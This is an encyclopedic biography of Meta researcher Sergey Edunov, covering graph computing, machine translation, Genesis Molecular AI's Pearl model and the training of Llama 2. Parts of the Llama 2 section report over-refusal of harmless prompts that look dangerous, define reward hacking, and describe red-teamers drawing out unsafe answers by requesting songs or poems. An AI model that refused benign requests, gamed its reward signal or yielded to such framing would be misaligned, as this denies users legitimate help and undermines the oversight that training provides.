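# Sergey Edunov: from machine translation at Facebook AI Research to Llama and Genesis Molecular AI

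## Education, positions and early work on Facebook's social graph

Sergey Edunov is an engineer and research manager, best known for helping to lead the training of Llama 2 and Llama 3, large language models from Meta, the company that runs Facebook. He worked at Meta for about ten years, possibly longer, first on software for analysing the network of friendships on Facebook, then on machine translation, and finally on Llama. He is now chief technology officer of Genesis Molecular AI, a Californian company that builds AI models for drug design.

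Neural networks recur throughout his career. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many steps of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and a model is a network with a particular set of parameters. Training means running the network on a large collection of data and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that its output fits the data better. Inference means running the trained model on a new input. Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and generate it by predicting one token at a time. Training and inference both require enormous numbers of multiplications, so developers run them on GPUs, chips that do thousands of such operations at once.

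The company Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 but kept the old name for its social network. Its AI research laboratory is FAIR, which first stood for Facebook AI Research and later for Fundamental AI Research. Llama 2 and Llama 3 came from a separate division, Meta's generative AI (GenAI) organization.

### Career outline

The fullest outline of Edunov's career is in a press release of 2 December 2025 announcing his appointment at Genesis Molecular AI, his present employer (Genesis Molecular AI, 2025). According to the company, he holds a master's degree in applied physics and mathematics from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, has more than 20 years of experience, and held software engineering jobs in several unnamed industries. At Facebook he first worked on Apache Giraph, a system for computing on very large networks. He then led translation research at FAIR, and later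 worked on Llama as a senior director of AI research in the GenAI organization. Genesis hired him as senior vice president of foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks.

Edunov said on the Latent Space podcast episode *The Coolest Diffusion Research Isn't in LLMs* (2026) that he studied physics, went into software engineering after graduating, and assumed he would never need physics again. He later found that machine learning involved much of the same thinking, and he described his move to Genesis as a way of returning to his roots in physics.

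The hosts of that episode, dated 1 July 2026, introduced him as chief technology officer. He already had that title on his staff page, Genesis Molecular AI's *Sergey Edunov*, in May 2026. He said on the podcast that he had joined the company as CTO, which does not quite match the press release. Either he was shortening the story or he got the new title soon after he arrived.

Genesis gives no start dates for any of these jobs and no date for his departure from Meta. In August 2013 Facebook published an account of its work on Giraph that thanked every member of the graph-processing team by name, and Edunov was not on the list. Ching, Edunov and colleagues' *One Trillion Edges*, a 2015 paper on the same system, lists him second of five authors, with a Facebook address. So he probably joined the team between those dates, though he could have worked elsewhere in the company before that. He was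 still publishing graph research in 2016, and Genesis places his time at FAIR after the graph work, so he most likely moved there that year or later.

The date he left Meta is less clear, but he seems to have left in the second half of 2025. A subheading in the Business Wire version of the Genesis Molecular AI release describes him as a "Former Meta Superintelligence Senior Director", and Meta adopted the superintelligence name for its AI division only in mid-2025.

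Sources also differ on his rank at Meta. The technology news site VentureBeat called him a director of engineering, while Genesis calls him a former senior director of AI research. He may have held the two titles in different years.

### Genesis Molecular AI and its Pearl model

Genesis Molecular AI, formerly Genesis Therapeutics, grew out of AI research at Stanford University. Its founder, Evan Feinberg, is still chief executive. The company supplies AI models to drug makers and also develops its own drugs. Its *Who We Are* page lists a $200 million funding round in 2023 and partnerships with the drug makers Gilead and Incyte that brought in $65 million upfront.

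Its best-known model is Pearl, short for "Placing Every Atom in the Right Location". Many drugs are small molecules that work by fitting into a pocket of a protein, which often changes shape to let them in. Pearl takes the protein's amino acid sequence and the small molecule's chemical structure and predicts the position of every atom in both, a task called cofolding. It uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. Pearl starts with the atoms in random positions and removes the randomness step by step. Good training examples are scarce. Edunov put the public collection of experimentally determined structures at about 200,000, and Genesis supplements it with artificial examples from physics simulations.

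In *Pearl*, Dobles, Jovic and colleagues (2025) tested the model of the same name on Runs N' Poses, a public set of protein structures with small molecules bound to them. Pearl succeeded on 85.2% of the structures, compared with 74.4% for AlphaFold 3, the Google DeepMind model that set the previous standard. A prediction counted as a success if the small molecule was physically plausible and its atoms were within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true positions, on a root-mean-square average. Only the best of the model's five predictions for each structure counted.

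That threshold is lenient, and Genesis's own leaders have criticised it. Edunov pointed out on the podcast that a prediction can have a whole ring of atoms flipped and still pass at 2 ångströms. He and Feinberg want a threshold of 1 ångström, because a chemist designing the next version of a molecule needs to know which of its atoms touch the protein.

Edunov should not get credit for Pearl. Genesis Molecular AI published *Introducing Pearl* (2025) on 28 October, five weeks before it announced his appointment, and the technical report does not list him as an author.

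*Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) presented the follow-up, DeCAF-Pearl, in June 2026. Edunov is not one of its ten authors either, and the acknowledgments thank the Genesis research team as a whole without naming him. The paper aims to reduce the computation that diffusion requires. Pearl has to run its network at least 200 times to produce a structure, because each run removes only a little of the randomness. DeCAF-Pearl is a second network, trained to imitate Pearl, that covers long stretches of the process at once and needs 40 runs. On 196 test structures, with five attempts each, it succeeded on 76.0%, against 77.0% for the version of Pearl it imitates, a difference that is not statistically significant. With a single attempt the gap was wider, at 64.8% against 67.8%.

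The speed matters most for screening, where a company tests a whole library of molecules against one protein. In *Researchers develop AI model that makes large-scale molecular screening practical*, an article for Imperial College London, Ntumba reports a rate of a million molecules in about 18 hours on 64 GPUs, or roughly four seconds of GPU time per molecule. These results are computational, and it remains to be seen how well the model does in real drug programmes.

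Edunov's own work at Genesis is less clear from public sources, but he has explained the company's technical plan. On the podcast, he compared it to the way developers improved language models. One part is to train on more data, which for Genesis means more simulated structures. Another is to use more computation at inference, with physics steering each structure as the model refines it. He was most excited about reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. The feedback could come from physics calculations at first, and eventually from laboratory measurements of molecules the model had proposed. He said there were early signs of it working.

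He also spoke for the company about a newer test of Pearl, on 802 structures from a project called OpenBind. The structures all show small molecules bound to the same protein from the virus EV-A71, and part of that protein moves when a molecule binds. "We are basically correct for every single pose," he said. Latent Space reported that Pearl beat every public model, often by a wide margin. But the podcast's writer noted that Genesis and some of its strongest competitors keep their models closed, so outsiders can't compare them properly.

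### Computing on a trillion connections

Before he turned to AI, Edunov worked at Facebook on graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, with connections between them, called edges. In Facebook's social graph, the vertices are mostly people and the edges are friendships, subscriptions and similar connections. At the end of 2014, the site had 1.39 billion active users and more than 400 billion edges, while the largest of the popular public test graphs had 6.6 billion edges.

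Facebook's engineers chose Giraph in 2012, after comparing it with two other systems. Giraph is an open-source program loosely modelled on Google's Pregel system. Each machine in a cluster holds some of the graph's vertices, and the computation runs in rounds. In each round, every vertex reads the messages its neighbours sent in the previous round, updates its value, and sends new messages along its edges. No vertex starts the next round until all of them have finished.

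PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, fits this scheme well. It gives a high score to a vertex that other high-scoring vertices point to. In each round, every vertex computes its new score from the sum of the shares it has just received, then divides that score among its outgoing edges. After enough rounds, the scores stabilize.

Ching and colleagues preferred predictable execution to letting every vertex run at its own pace. Letting vertices run independently can produce an answer sooner, but results may differ between runs, which makes it hard to tell whether a bug is in the system or in an application. Messages can also pile up until a machine runs out of memory.

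Giraph originally could not handle Facebook's data, and the team describes three main fixes. The first was to run a single worker on each machine with many threads, which are parallel streams of work that share the same memory. Before this, Giraph could gain speed only by adding more separate worker processes. On tasks limited by processor speed, the speedup was almost proportional to the number of threads.

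Memory was a bigger obstacle. Giraph stored each piece of data as a separate Java object, and the overhead from these objects could increase memory use as much as tenfold. The engineers instead packed the edges of each vertex into one string of bytes. They could then estimate the memory for a graph by multiplying the number of edges by the bytes per edge and adding half again for waste. If an edge takes eight bytes, enough for one long identification number, a trillion edges need about 12 terabytes. Spread across 200 machines, that is 60 gigabytes each, which is a lot but within the capacity of ordinary servers.

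The last repair was to aggregators, running totals that every vertex can add to and read, such as the sum of all errors in a round. Originally they passed through a coordination service that stored at most a megabyte per entry. Early versions of Giraph failed when some teams at Facebook tried to sort users into hundreds of thousands of clusters, with an aggregator for the centre of each. Sending the totals straight to a master machine helped, but the master became a bottleneck as the number of workers grew. So the team "sharded" the aggregators, assigning each at random to a worker that collects the partial totals, combines them and passes on the result.

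With these changes and some later improvements to messaging, Giraph ran one round of PageRank on more than a trillion edges in under three minutes, using 200 machines. On 400 billion edges, a round took about five minutes in Giraph and 600 minutes in Hive, the data-warehouse software that Facebook had used for such jobs. But Hive writes to disk between steps, which suits one-off queries much better than calculations that repeat. A fairer comparison is with GraphX, a graph system built on the newer Spark software. Facebook later found that Giraph could handle graphs at least 50 times larger than GraphX could, although GraphX made some programming tasks easier.

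The threading, memory layout and sharded aggregators were probably the work of Edunov's colleagues, several of whom were there before him. All three appear in Facebook's August 2013 post, which does not list him among the team members. By then, Giraph could already process a trillion edges in under four minutes per iteration.

The 2015 paper includes material that the earlier post lacks, such as a technique called superstep splitting. One Facebook application scored how closely people were linked through mutual friends, which required each person's vertex to send its list of friends to all of those friends. With 200 machines, each machine would have had to send 850 gigabytes of messages, far more than it could hold. Sending the messages in 50 batches and updating the scores after each one reduced this to 17 gigabytes at a time. The paper has five authors and does not list their individual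 contributions, so it is unclear whether Edunov worked on this technique.

### Degrees of separation

Edunov's role is clearer in a 2016 study published by Facebook, on which he is the first of five authors. The researchers started from the old idea that a chain of about six acquaintances links any two people on Earth, and investigated how long the chains are on Facebook.

Edunov and his colleagues estimated how many different people each user can reach within one step, two steps and so on, because an exact count is not practical. Somebody with 100 friends, each of whom has 100 friends, can reach 10,000 people in two steps and a million in three, with many people counted more than once. To count exactly, a program would have to keep a list for each of 1.59 billion users and remove the duplicates. They instead used the Flajolet-Martin algorithm, which estimates the number of distinct items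 without keeping a list of them.

The method starts by giving each person a random whole number, called a hash, written in binary. About half of these numbers end in 0, a quarter end in 00, and an eighth end in 000. A long run of zeroes at the end is rare, so a group that has one is probably large. If the longest run among a group's hashes is *n* zeroes, the group has roughly *c* × 2ⁿ members, where *c* is a fixed constant.

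Facebook combined friends' numbers with bitwise OR, which lines up two binary numbers and writes a 1 wherever either has a 1. Each person needs to pass on a mark recording how many zeroes their hash ends in, with a single 1 in the matching position. The post loosely describes this as combining the hashes themselves, but that would erase zeroes, because 1101 OR 0110 gives 1111. Here is a small example, a chain of four people in which Ana knows Ben, Ben knows Cleo, and Cleo knows Dev.

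| Person | Hash | Zeroes at the end | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1101 | 0 | 0001 |
| Ben | 0110 | 1 | 0010 |
| Cleo | 1011 | 0 | 0001 |
| Dev | 1100 | 2 | 0100 |

In the first round everyone combines their own mark with their friends' marks. Ana gets 0001 OR 0010, which is 0011. Ben also gets 0011, and Cleo, who hears from both Ben and Dev, gets 0111. In the second round Ana combines her record with Ben's and still has 0011, while Ben gets 0111 from Cleo. In the third round Ana gets 0111 from Ben.

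The leftmost 1 in Ana's record shows the longest run of zeroes so far. That run is one zero long after the first round, one after the second and two after the third. With *c* set to 1 for simplicity, the estimates are two, two and four people within one, two and three steps, counting Ana herself. The true numbers are two, three and four. Subtracting each estimate from the next gives the number of people at each exact distance, and these numbers give an average distance of 2.33 steps for Ana. The correct average is 2. One hash per person gives only a rough estimate, but the calculation can be repeated with different hashes to improve accuracy.

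Using OR solves duplicates, because receiving the same mark twice changes nothing. The record also stays the same length however many people it covers. That suits Giraph well, since each vertex only has to send one short message to each friend in each round.

The average distance between two people was 4.57 steps, or 3.57 intermediaries. Within the United States, the average was 3.46 intermediaries. Edunov and his co-authors printed their own averages next to their names, and his was also 3.46. A 2011 study had found an average of 3.74 intermediaries among the 721 million people then on the site, and Edunov and his co-authors took the drop as a sign that the world had grown more closely connected.

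The data support a narrower claim, because they cover only people active on Facebook, who made up well under half of the world's population and may not be typical of the rest. The two studies also looked at very different groups of users, and the post gives no margin of error, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from people making more friends and how much from who had joined since.

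## Machine translation experiments and the fairseq toolkit

Edunov was working on machine translation by 2017. He and his colleagues dated the first version of fairseq, their software for training translation models, to that year. Over the next five years he co-wrote translation papers at FAIR, at first in groups of four or five and later in much larger teams.

### How neural translation works

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network to turn a sentence in one language into a sentence in another. Its encoder converts the source sentence into lists of numbers that represent the words in context, and its decoder produces the translation one token at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the source sentence and the tokens already produced. Edunov's group used the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published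 in 2017 and that later became the basis of most large language models.

The network learns from parallel text, which is sentences paired with human translations. Parliamentary proceedings and multilingual websites supply a lot of it, but far more text in any one language has never been translated. Much of Edunov's research looked for ways to work around the shortage of parallel text.

Researchers usually scored their systems with BLEU, which compares the machine's output with a human translation called the reference. It takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, does the same for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four shares:

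BLEU = 100 × *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four shares, and *b* is a penalty that falls below 1 when the output is shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the committee met again on Tuesday morning" and the output differs only in using "gathered" instead of "met". The shares are 6/7, 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4, so one reasonable synonym lowers the score from 100 to 49. Such effects partly even out over a test set of thousands of sentences, but BLEU still measures resemblance to one translator's wording rather than quality as such.

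Most of the test sets came from WMT, an annual translation competition that uses news articles. The original Transformer scored 28.4 on WMT's 2014 English–German set.

### Faster training

Training a good translation model took days, which limited how many ideas a researcher could try. In *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018), Ott, Edunov and colleagues tried to shorten training without changing the model. They measured how long it took to reach a fixed score on sentences outside the training data. With ordinary settings, one machine with eight GPUs took 1,429 minutes, almost a day.

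The biggest cut in training time on that machine came from using 16-bit arithmetic. Software normally stores each number in a network in 32 bits. The team's GPUs could multiply 16-bit numbers several times faster, but 16 bits cover a much smaller range, and the adjustments that training calculates are often so small that they would round to zero. So the team scaled the numbers up before calculating the adjustments and scaled them back down afterwards. They also kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters so that small changes could still add up. Training time fell to 495 minutes with no loss of accuracy.

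Ott and colleagues then made the updates larger and less frequent. Each GPU processes a batch of sentences and computes how every parameter should change, and then the GPUs pool their results. The slowest batch took more than four times as long as the fastest, which left some GPUs idle. Letting each GPU process 16 batches before pooling increased the text used for each update from about 25,000 tokens to about 400,000. This evened out the differences in processing time and allowed the model to take bigger steps at each update, which cut training time to 311 minutes. Fitting more text into the memory freed by 16-bit numbers reduced it to 294 minutes.

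With 16 machines and 128 GPUs, the job took 32 minutes, partly because the machines exchanged results while the rest of the calculation was still running. Communication still took up time, so the 16 machines used about 68 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 39 for the single machine.

The effect on quality was more mixed. After 85 minutes of training on 128 GPUs, the English–German model scored 29.3 BLEU, barely above the previous best of 29.2. The English–French score improved more, from 41.5 to 43.2. Adding about 140 million sentence pairs from the web raised the English–German score to 29.8, but a similar addition lowered the English–French score to 42.1.

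### Back-translation

Faster training made it practical to use much more text. Two months later, Edunov, Ott, Michael Auli and David Grangier published *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), with Edunov as first author. Back-translation turns untranslated text into extra training pairs. Other researchers had used it with older translation systems by 2011 and with neural ones by 2016. Edunov and his co-authors applied it to hundreds of millions of sentences and compared ways of generating the artificial text.

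To build an English-to-German translation model, for example, the researchers first train a German-to-English model on the parallel text they have. They then use it to translate German sentences that people wrote, such as "Diese gegensätzlichen Auffassungen von Fairness liegen nicht nur der politischen Debatte zugrunde." A human translator translated this as "These competing principles of fairness underlie not only the political debate." The model's most likely translation was "These conflicting interpretations of fairness are not solely based on the political debate." The researchers pair the model's English with the original German, add the pair to the real parallel text, and train the English-to-German model on the combined text.

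The machine's English is fluent but reverses the relation. In the German, the debate rests on the interpretations. This error does less harm than one might expect, because the artificial English serves only as input and the German that the final model learns to write is always genuine.

The team compared several ways of choosing the English words. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search, the usual method, keeps the five most promising partial translations at each step and picks the best at the end. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so an unlikely word is sometimes chosen. For the sentence above, sampling put "Mr President" at the start, although the German contains no form of address. The phrase probably came from speeches in the European Parliament, which were part of the model's training data.

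Another method added noise to the output of beam search by deleting a tenth of the words, replacing another tenth with a filler, and shuffling the rest within a few places. The example became "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not BLANK based on the political debate".

In the main comparison, the researchers added 24 million artificial pairs to 5.2 million real ones and averaged BLEU over five years of WMT test sets. In a separate analysis, they measured the perplexity of the artificial English, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word under a language model. Predictable text has low perplexity. Human-written English had a perplexity of 75.

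| Method for the artificial English | Average BLEU of the final model | Perplexity of the English |
|---|---|---|
| None (real pairs only) | 31.00 | – |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 31.96 | – |
| Sampling from the ten likeliest tokens | 32.94 | 87 |
| Beam search with noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |
| Unrestricted sampling | 33.51 | 500 |

The messier text worked better, which Edunov and his co-authors attributed to how little a model can learn from sentences that are too regular. Beam search always chooses the most likely wording when several are possible, so its English lacks the variety of real English. The final model quickly fitted these pairs and then learned little more from them. Sampled text gives it more varied phrasing, and noise trains it to handle missing and reordered words. But unpredictability can't fully explain the result, since the noised text was far less predictable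 than the sampled text and did no better.

Sampling's advantage also depends on having a decent model. When the researchers cut the real parallel text to 80,000 sentence pairs, the German-to-English model became so poor that sampling did harm, and beam search worked better. With 640,000 pairs, sampling already worked better than beam search.

They also compared artificial pairs with real ones. Starting from a model trained on 640,000 pairs, they added the rest of their parallel text, with either the human-written English or machine-translated English. The artificial version gave 83% of the real version's improvement on news and 67% on a mixture of text types.

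For the largest English–German experiment, they back-translated 226 million German news sentences. They sampled each real sentence pair 16 times as often as each artificial one, so about a quarter of the training examples were real. The model scored 35.0 BLEU on the 2014 test set, nearly six points above the team's result from two months earlier. The commercial translator DeepL, which used its own high-quality parallel text, had reported 33.3. DeepL scored slightly higher on English–French, 45.9 to 45.6. These scores depend on how the software splits text into words, and the same English–German translations scored 33.8 with a standardised tool.

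### The dispute over translated test sentences

A combination of six of these models ranked first in the human evaluation of WMT's 2018 English–German competition but sixth by BLEU. Researchers soon found a pattern in the BLEU scores that raised doubts about back-translation.

Journalists wrote some of the test set's sentences in English, and translators put them into German to provide the references. The other sentences were originally in German, so the English that the systems received was itself a translation. Translated text, or "translationese", tends to be simpler and more standardised than original writing. Facebook's entry scored 46.1 on the sentences originally in German, well ahead of every other system, but 45.8 on those originally in English, where nine of the 15 other systems scored higher.

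Back-translation trains a model on translated input and original output, the same combination on which the entry did so well. Critics suspected that back-translation had only taught the model to handle translationese. If so, it would be of little practical use, because people mostly want to translate original text.

Edunov, Ott and colleagues tested this objection in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation* (2019), which they presented at a conference in 2020. They paid professionals to translate the German references back into English, which gave them an original and a translationese English version of each sentence with the same German reference. If back-translation helped only with translationese, the model that used it should have gained far more than an ordinary model when the input switched from original to translated English.

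The ordinary English–German model rose from 33.7 to 39.7 BLEU and the back-translation model from 32.3 to 39.2. The 0.9-point difference between those gains is much too small to explain why the back-translation model went from 1.4 points behind on one half of the test set to 7.6 points ahead on the other.

The researchers then asked professional translators to rate the output from 1 to 100 for correctness and completeness, without telling them which system had produced it. The table gives the results for input that was not itself a translation. The human ratings are in standard deviations above or below each rater's own average.

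| Direction | BLEU, ordinary model | BLEU, back-translation | Human rating, ordinary model | Human rating, back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German–English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English–Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian–English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

The translators preferred back-translation in all four directions, and every difference was statistically significant. They also saw a larger improvement on original text than on translationese, the reverse of what the critics expected.

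Edunov and colleagues said BLEU scores didn't reflect the difference because of the references. When the input is original text, the reference is a translation, and the two models' outputs resembled translationese equally closely. The back-translation model's German was much closer to the way Germans write, but that doesn't raise its BLEU score. Native speakers who compared the English–German outputs without seeing the source found the back-translation model more fluent 50 times and the ordinary one 33 times. Results were similar in the two other directions tested.

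The ratings are convincing evidence against the claim that back-translation helps only with translated input, but they don't show how much of the improvement was in accuracy. The raters were supposed to judge correctness and completeness, but smoother writing may have influenced their scores. The team was also defending its own method, though the ratings were blind and WMT's human evaluators had ranked the team's 2018 entry first. Edunov and colleagues recommended using human judges where possible, and otherwise supplementing BLEU with a language model that measures fluency.

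### fairseq

The team used fairseq for these experiments. It is FAIR's open-source toolkit for models that turn one sequence into another, and it handles the parts of training that most projects share, such as grouping sentences of similar length, dividing work among GPUs, and 16-bit arithmetic. A researcher can replace the network design, the measure of error or the training schedule without rewriting the rest. Fairseq also speeds up the finished model. According to the toolkit's paper, *fairseq* (2019), storing the results of earlier steps can make translation up to ten times faster, and 16-bit arithmetic adds another 54%.

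Jonas Gehring wrote the original version of fairseq in the programming language Lua. Edunov worked on its replacement, built on PyTorch, a library for training neural networks in Python. In the credits for an early release, Facebook AI Research listed Edunov, Ott and Sam Gross, "in no particular order", as the PyTorch version's original authors. The recommended citation on the fairseq package page lists eight authors, with Ott first and Edunov second.

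The public code history partly shows who did what. In the log for fairseq (2018), which covers January to May, Edunov prepared scripts for WMT data, made text handling more flexible, and kept the code compatible with new versions of PyTorch. Ott added training across several machines and reorganised the code into replaceable parts. Ott's later update, *0.4.0 -> 0.5.0*, added the Transformer, 16-bit training and larger batches. But several entries are bulk transfers of code from inside Facebook, and the person who transferred the code may not have written it. Edunov was clearly one of the toolkit's founders, and Ott seems to have done more of the public work in 2018.

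fairseq spread well beyond translation. Researchers used it for RoBERTa, a model for analysing text, and wav2vec, which learns from recorded speech. The project's list of news stops in June 2022, and Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded the last code change in January 2025. By then FAIR had a successor. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a Meta paper on translating speech and text, introduced fairseq2, which FAIR describes as a new project written from scratch. Edunov is not among its six listed authors.

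### More languages

Some of Edunov's later research dealt with translation where parallel text is scarce. One approach was pretraining, in which a model learns from a large amount of ordinary text before it learns a particular task. Edunov was first author of a 2019 paper with Alexei Baevski and Auli that added a pretrained language model to a translation system. This gained up to 5.3 BLEU when parallel text was scarce, but the gains shrank as the amount of parallel text grew. He was also fifth of eight authors on mBART, a 2020 model in which the whole translation network was pretrained on many languages at once. It gained up to 12 BLEU for languages with little parallel text. His later work on Llama was mainly on pretraining.

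FAIR also looked for more parallel text and tried to depend less on English. For CCMatrix, presented at a conference in 2021, researchers searched 71 billion sentences from the web for pairs with the same meaning. They found 10.8 billion pairs across 90 languages, of which only 2.9 billion involved English. Edunov was third of six authors. He was also one of 17 authors of the 2020 paper on M2M-100, which translates directly between any two of 100 languages. He was fifth of six on Facebook's 2021 WMT entry, which ranked first by automatic scores in ten of its 14 translation directions. Facebook Research's *No Language Left Behind*, from 2022, extended direct translation to more than 200 languages, including Asturian and Luganda, and Edunov is one of its many authors. His contributions can't be determined from the order of names, and by this stage they may have been mostly management.

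Translation research has since moved to large language models. For WMT's 2026 competition, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) used them both to write several translations of each passage and to vote on the best, as described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets. In the tests for *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), machine translations were more accurate than the human reference, although accuracy is only one part of a good translation.

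## Leading the training of Llama 2 and Llama 3

Edunov's later work at Meta was on Llama, but he was not one of the people credited with the first version.

### The GenAI organization and the first Llama

Meta released that first version, LLaMA, on Friday 24 February 2023. The following Monday, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, which became the GenAI organization. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) named Ahmad Al-Dahle, formerly of Apple, as its head. The group brought together dozens of employees from teams across the company, according to the South China Morning Post's *Meta to form AI product team to keep up with chatbot competition*. Some, like Edunov, came from FAIR. One of them, a software engineer quoted in an article on Meta's careers site, liked having researchers and product teams in the same organization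 because ideas passed easily between them.

Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described the first Llama models in *LLaMA*. Edunov is not among the paper's 14 authors. The main idea was to train fairly small models on much more text than usual, because small models are cheaper to run once trained. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests.

Llama 2 followed in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists all 68 authors, including Edunov, under GenAI, so he had moved there by then. It is unclear exactly when he moved, or whether he was on the project when training began in January, before GenAI existed.

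### Edunov's place in the Llama 2 credits

An appendix to the Llama 2 paper lists Edunov under "Technical and Management Leadership", with Angela Fan, Melanie Kambadur, Sharan Narang, Aurelien Rodriguez and Robert Stojnic. Another seven authors are under "Science and Engineering Leadership", and the remaining 55 are core contributors or contributors. The authors also thank two executives above them, Al-Dahle and Manohar Paluri.

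Edunov may have been the most senior of the six. In the author list at the top of the paper, the other five appear together near the end, in alphabetical order. Edunov comes after them, second to last, although he would be first alphabetically. Research papers often reserve the last places for senior people, but the authors don't explain their order.

The appendix is good evidence that he helped run the project and that other people led the scientific and engineering work. But it doesn't define the groups, so readers can't tell from it whether he made technical decisions, wrote code or mainly managed people and resources. Outsiders have no basis for crediting him with any particular method or result in the paper.

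### How Meta trained Llama 2

The team first pretrained four models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, to predict the next token in a text. Each used 2 trillion tokens of publicly available text, about 40% more than the largest LLaMA models were trained on. Roughly 90% of the text was in English. The team left out data from Meta's own products and from certain sites with a lot of personal information. It used the most factual sources more heavily.

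The largest model took 1.7 million GPU hours to train, equivalent to 2,000 GPUs running for about five weeks. It scored 68.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, close to the 70.0% of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It was much weaker at programming, scoring 29.9% on the HumanEval test against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored far higher on both tests.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text but doesn't reliably follow instructions. To turn it into a chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, the team first used supervised fine-tuning, training the model on prompts and good answers written by people. The team set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, many of them poor or too similar to one another, and got better results from a smaller set written to its own standards. It stopped collecting these after 27,540 examples. When the researchers compared 180 human-written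 answers with the model's, the model's were often just as good, so they put more of their effort into asking people to compare answers.

For each comparison, a person wrote a prompt, read two answers from versions of the model, chose the better one and recorded how much better it was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and used them to train two reward models, which score answers to prompts. One scored helpfulness and the other safety, since the two can conflict. For example, detailed instructions for making a bomb may help the person who asked for them but are unsafe.

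Training adjusts a reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂ − *m*)

Here *r*₁ is the score of the answer the person chose, *r*₂ is the score of the other answer, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin *m* is larger when the person's preference was stronger. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 with a margin of 0 and 0.31 with a margin of 1, so a larger margin makes training push the scores further apart. If the other answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13 even with no margin.

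On Meta's own test pairs, the helpfulness reward model matched the human choice 63% of the time and the safety reward model about 65%. When people had rated one answer "significantly better", the figures rose to 81% for helpfulness and 94% for safety, so the scores were much more reliable on clear cases than on close ones.

The team then improved the chatbot over five successive versions. At first it relied mainly on rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the team fine-tuned the chatbot on the best. The team fine-tuned the smaller models on those answers too. By the third version the chatbot had become worse at some things, such as writing rhymes, because the team had used only answers from the previous version. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions solved the problem. The team also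 gathered new comparisons every week, since a reward model becomes less accurate when the chatbot's answers no longer resemble those the reward model was trained on.

For the final version, the team added proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, receives a reward, and shifts its parameters slightly towards answers that earn more:

reward = score − *β* × *D*

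*D* measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from those it had before this stage, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty for that change. Without it, a model can drift towards answers that the reward model scores highly but people don't like, which is called reward hacking.

The score usually came from the helpfulness model. The safety model's score replaced it if the team had marked the prompt as risky or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. In tests, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it.

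### Safety training and evaluation

The team also wrote examples of safe answers to dangerous requests and used a technique called context distillation. They put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a dangerous request, collected the model's safer answer, and trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. This sometimes made answers vague, so they kept the new answer only when the safety model scored it higher than the original.

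More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud, tried to provoke unsafe answers. It was easy to get such answers from early versions by requesting a song or poem on a forbidden subject. Over several rounds, the number of successful prompts each person found per hour against the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

For the main safety evaluation, the team collected about 2,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Three people rated each answer from 1, a severe violation, to 5, safe and very helpful. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the raters gave it a 1 or a 2. Llama 2-Chat's violation rate was similar to or lower than those of the other models, including ChatGPT. It did relatively badly on medical, legal and financial advice, sometimes because it failed to mention that it was not a professional.

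A low violation rate doesn't necessarily mean a better chatbot. Falcon, another open model, had about the same rate as the 34-billion-parameter Llama, around 4%, but its answers were less helpful and often only a sentence or two long. Falcon also did much worse in longer conversations than on single questions.

Touvron and colleagues warned that the prompts were limited, that the guidelines and the raters' judgements were subjective, and that the content standards were likely to favour Llama 2-Chat. The last of these is probably the most important limit, because Meta had trained its own model to meet its standards and then judged its competitors by similar ones. The tests were also in English, and Touvron and colleagues told developers to run their own before putting the model into a product.

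Safety training sometimes made the model overcautious. It wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts, but a much higher share of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

In a separate comparison of helpfulness, judges preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model to ChatGPT on 36% of prompts, rated the two equal on 31.5%, and preferred ChatGPT on about a third. The prompts did not test coding or reasoning.

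### The argument over open release

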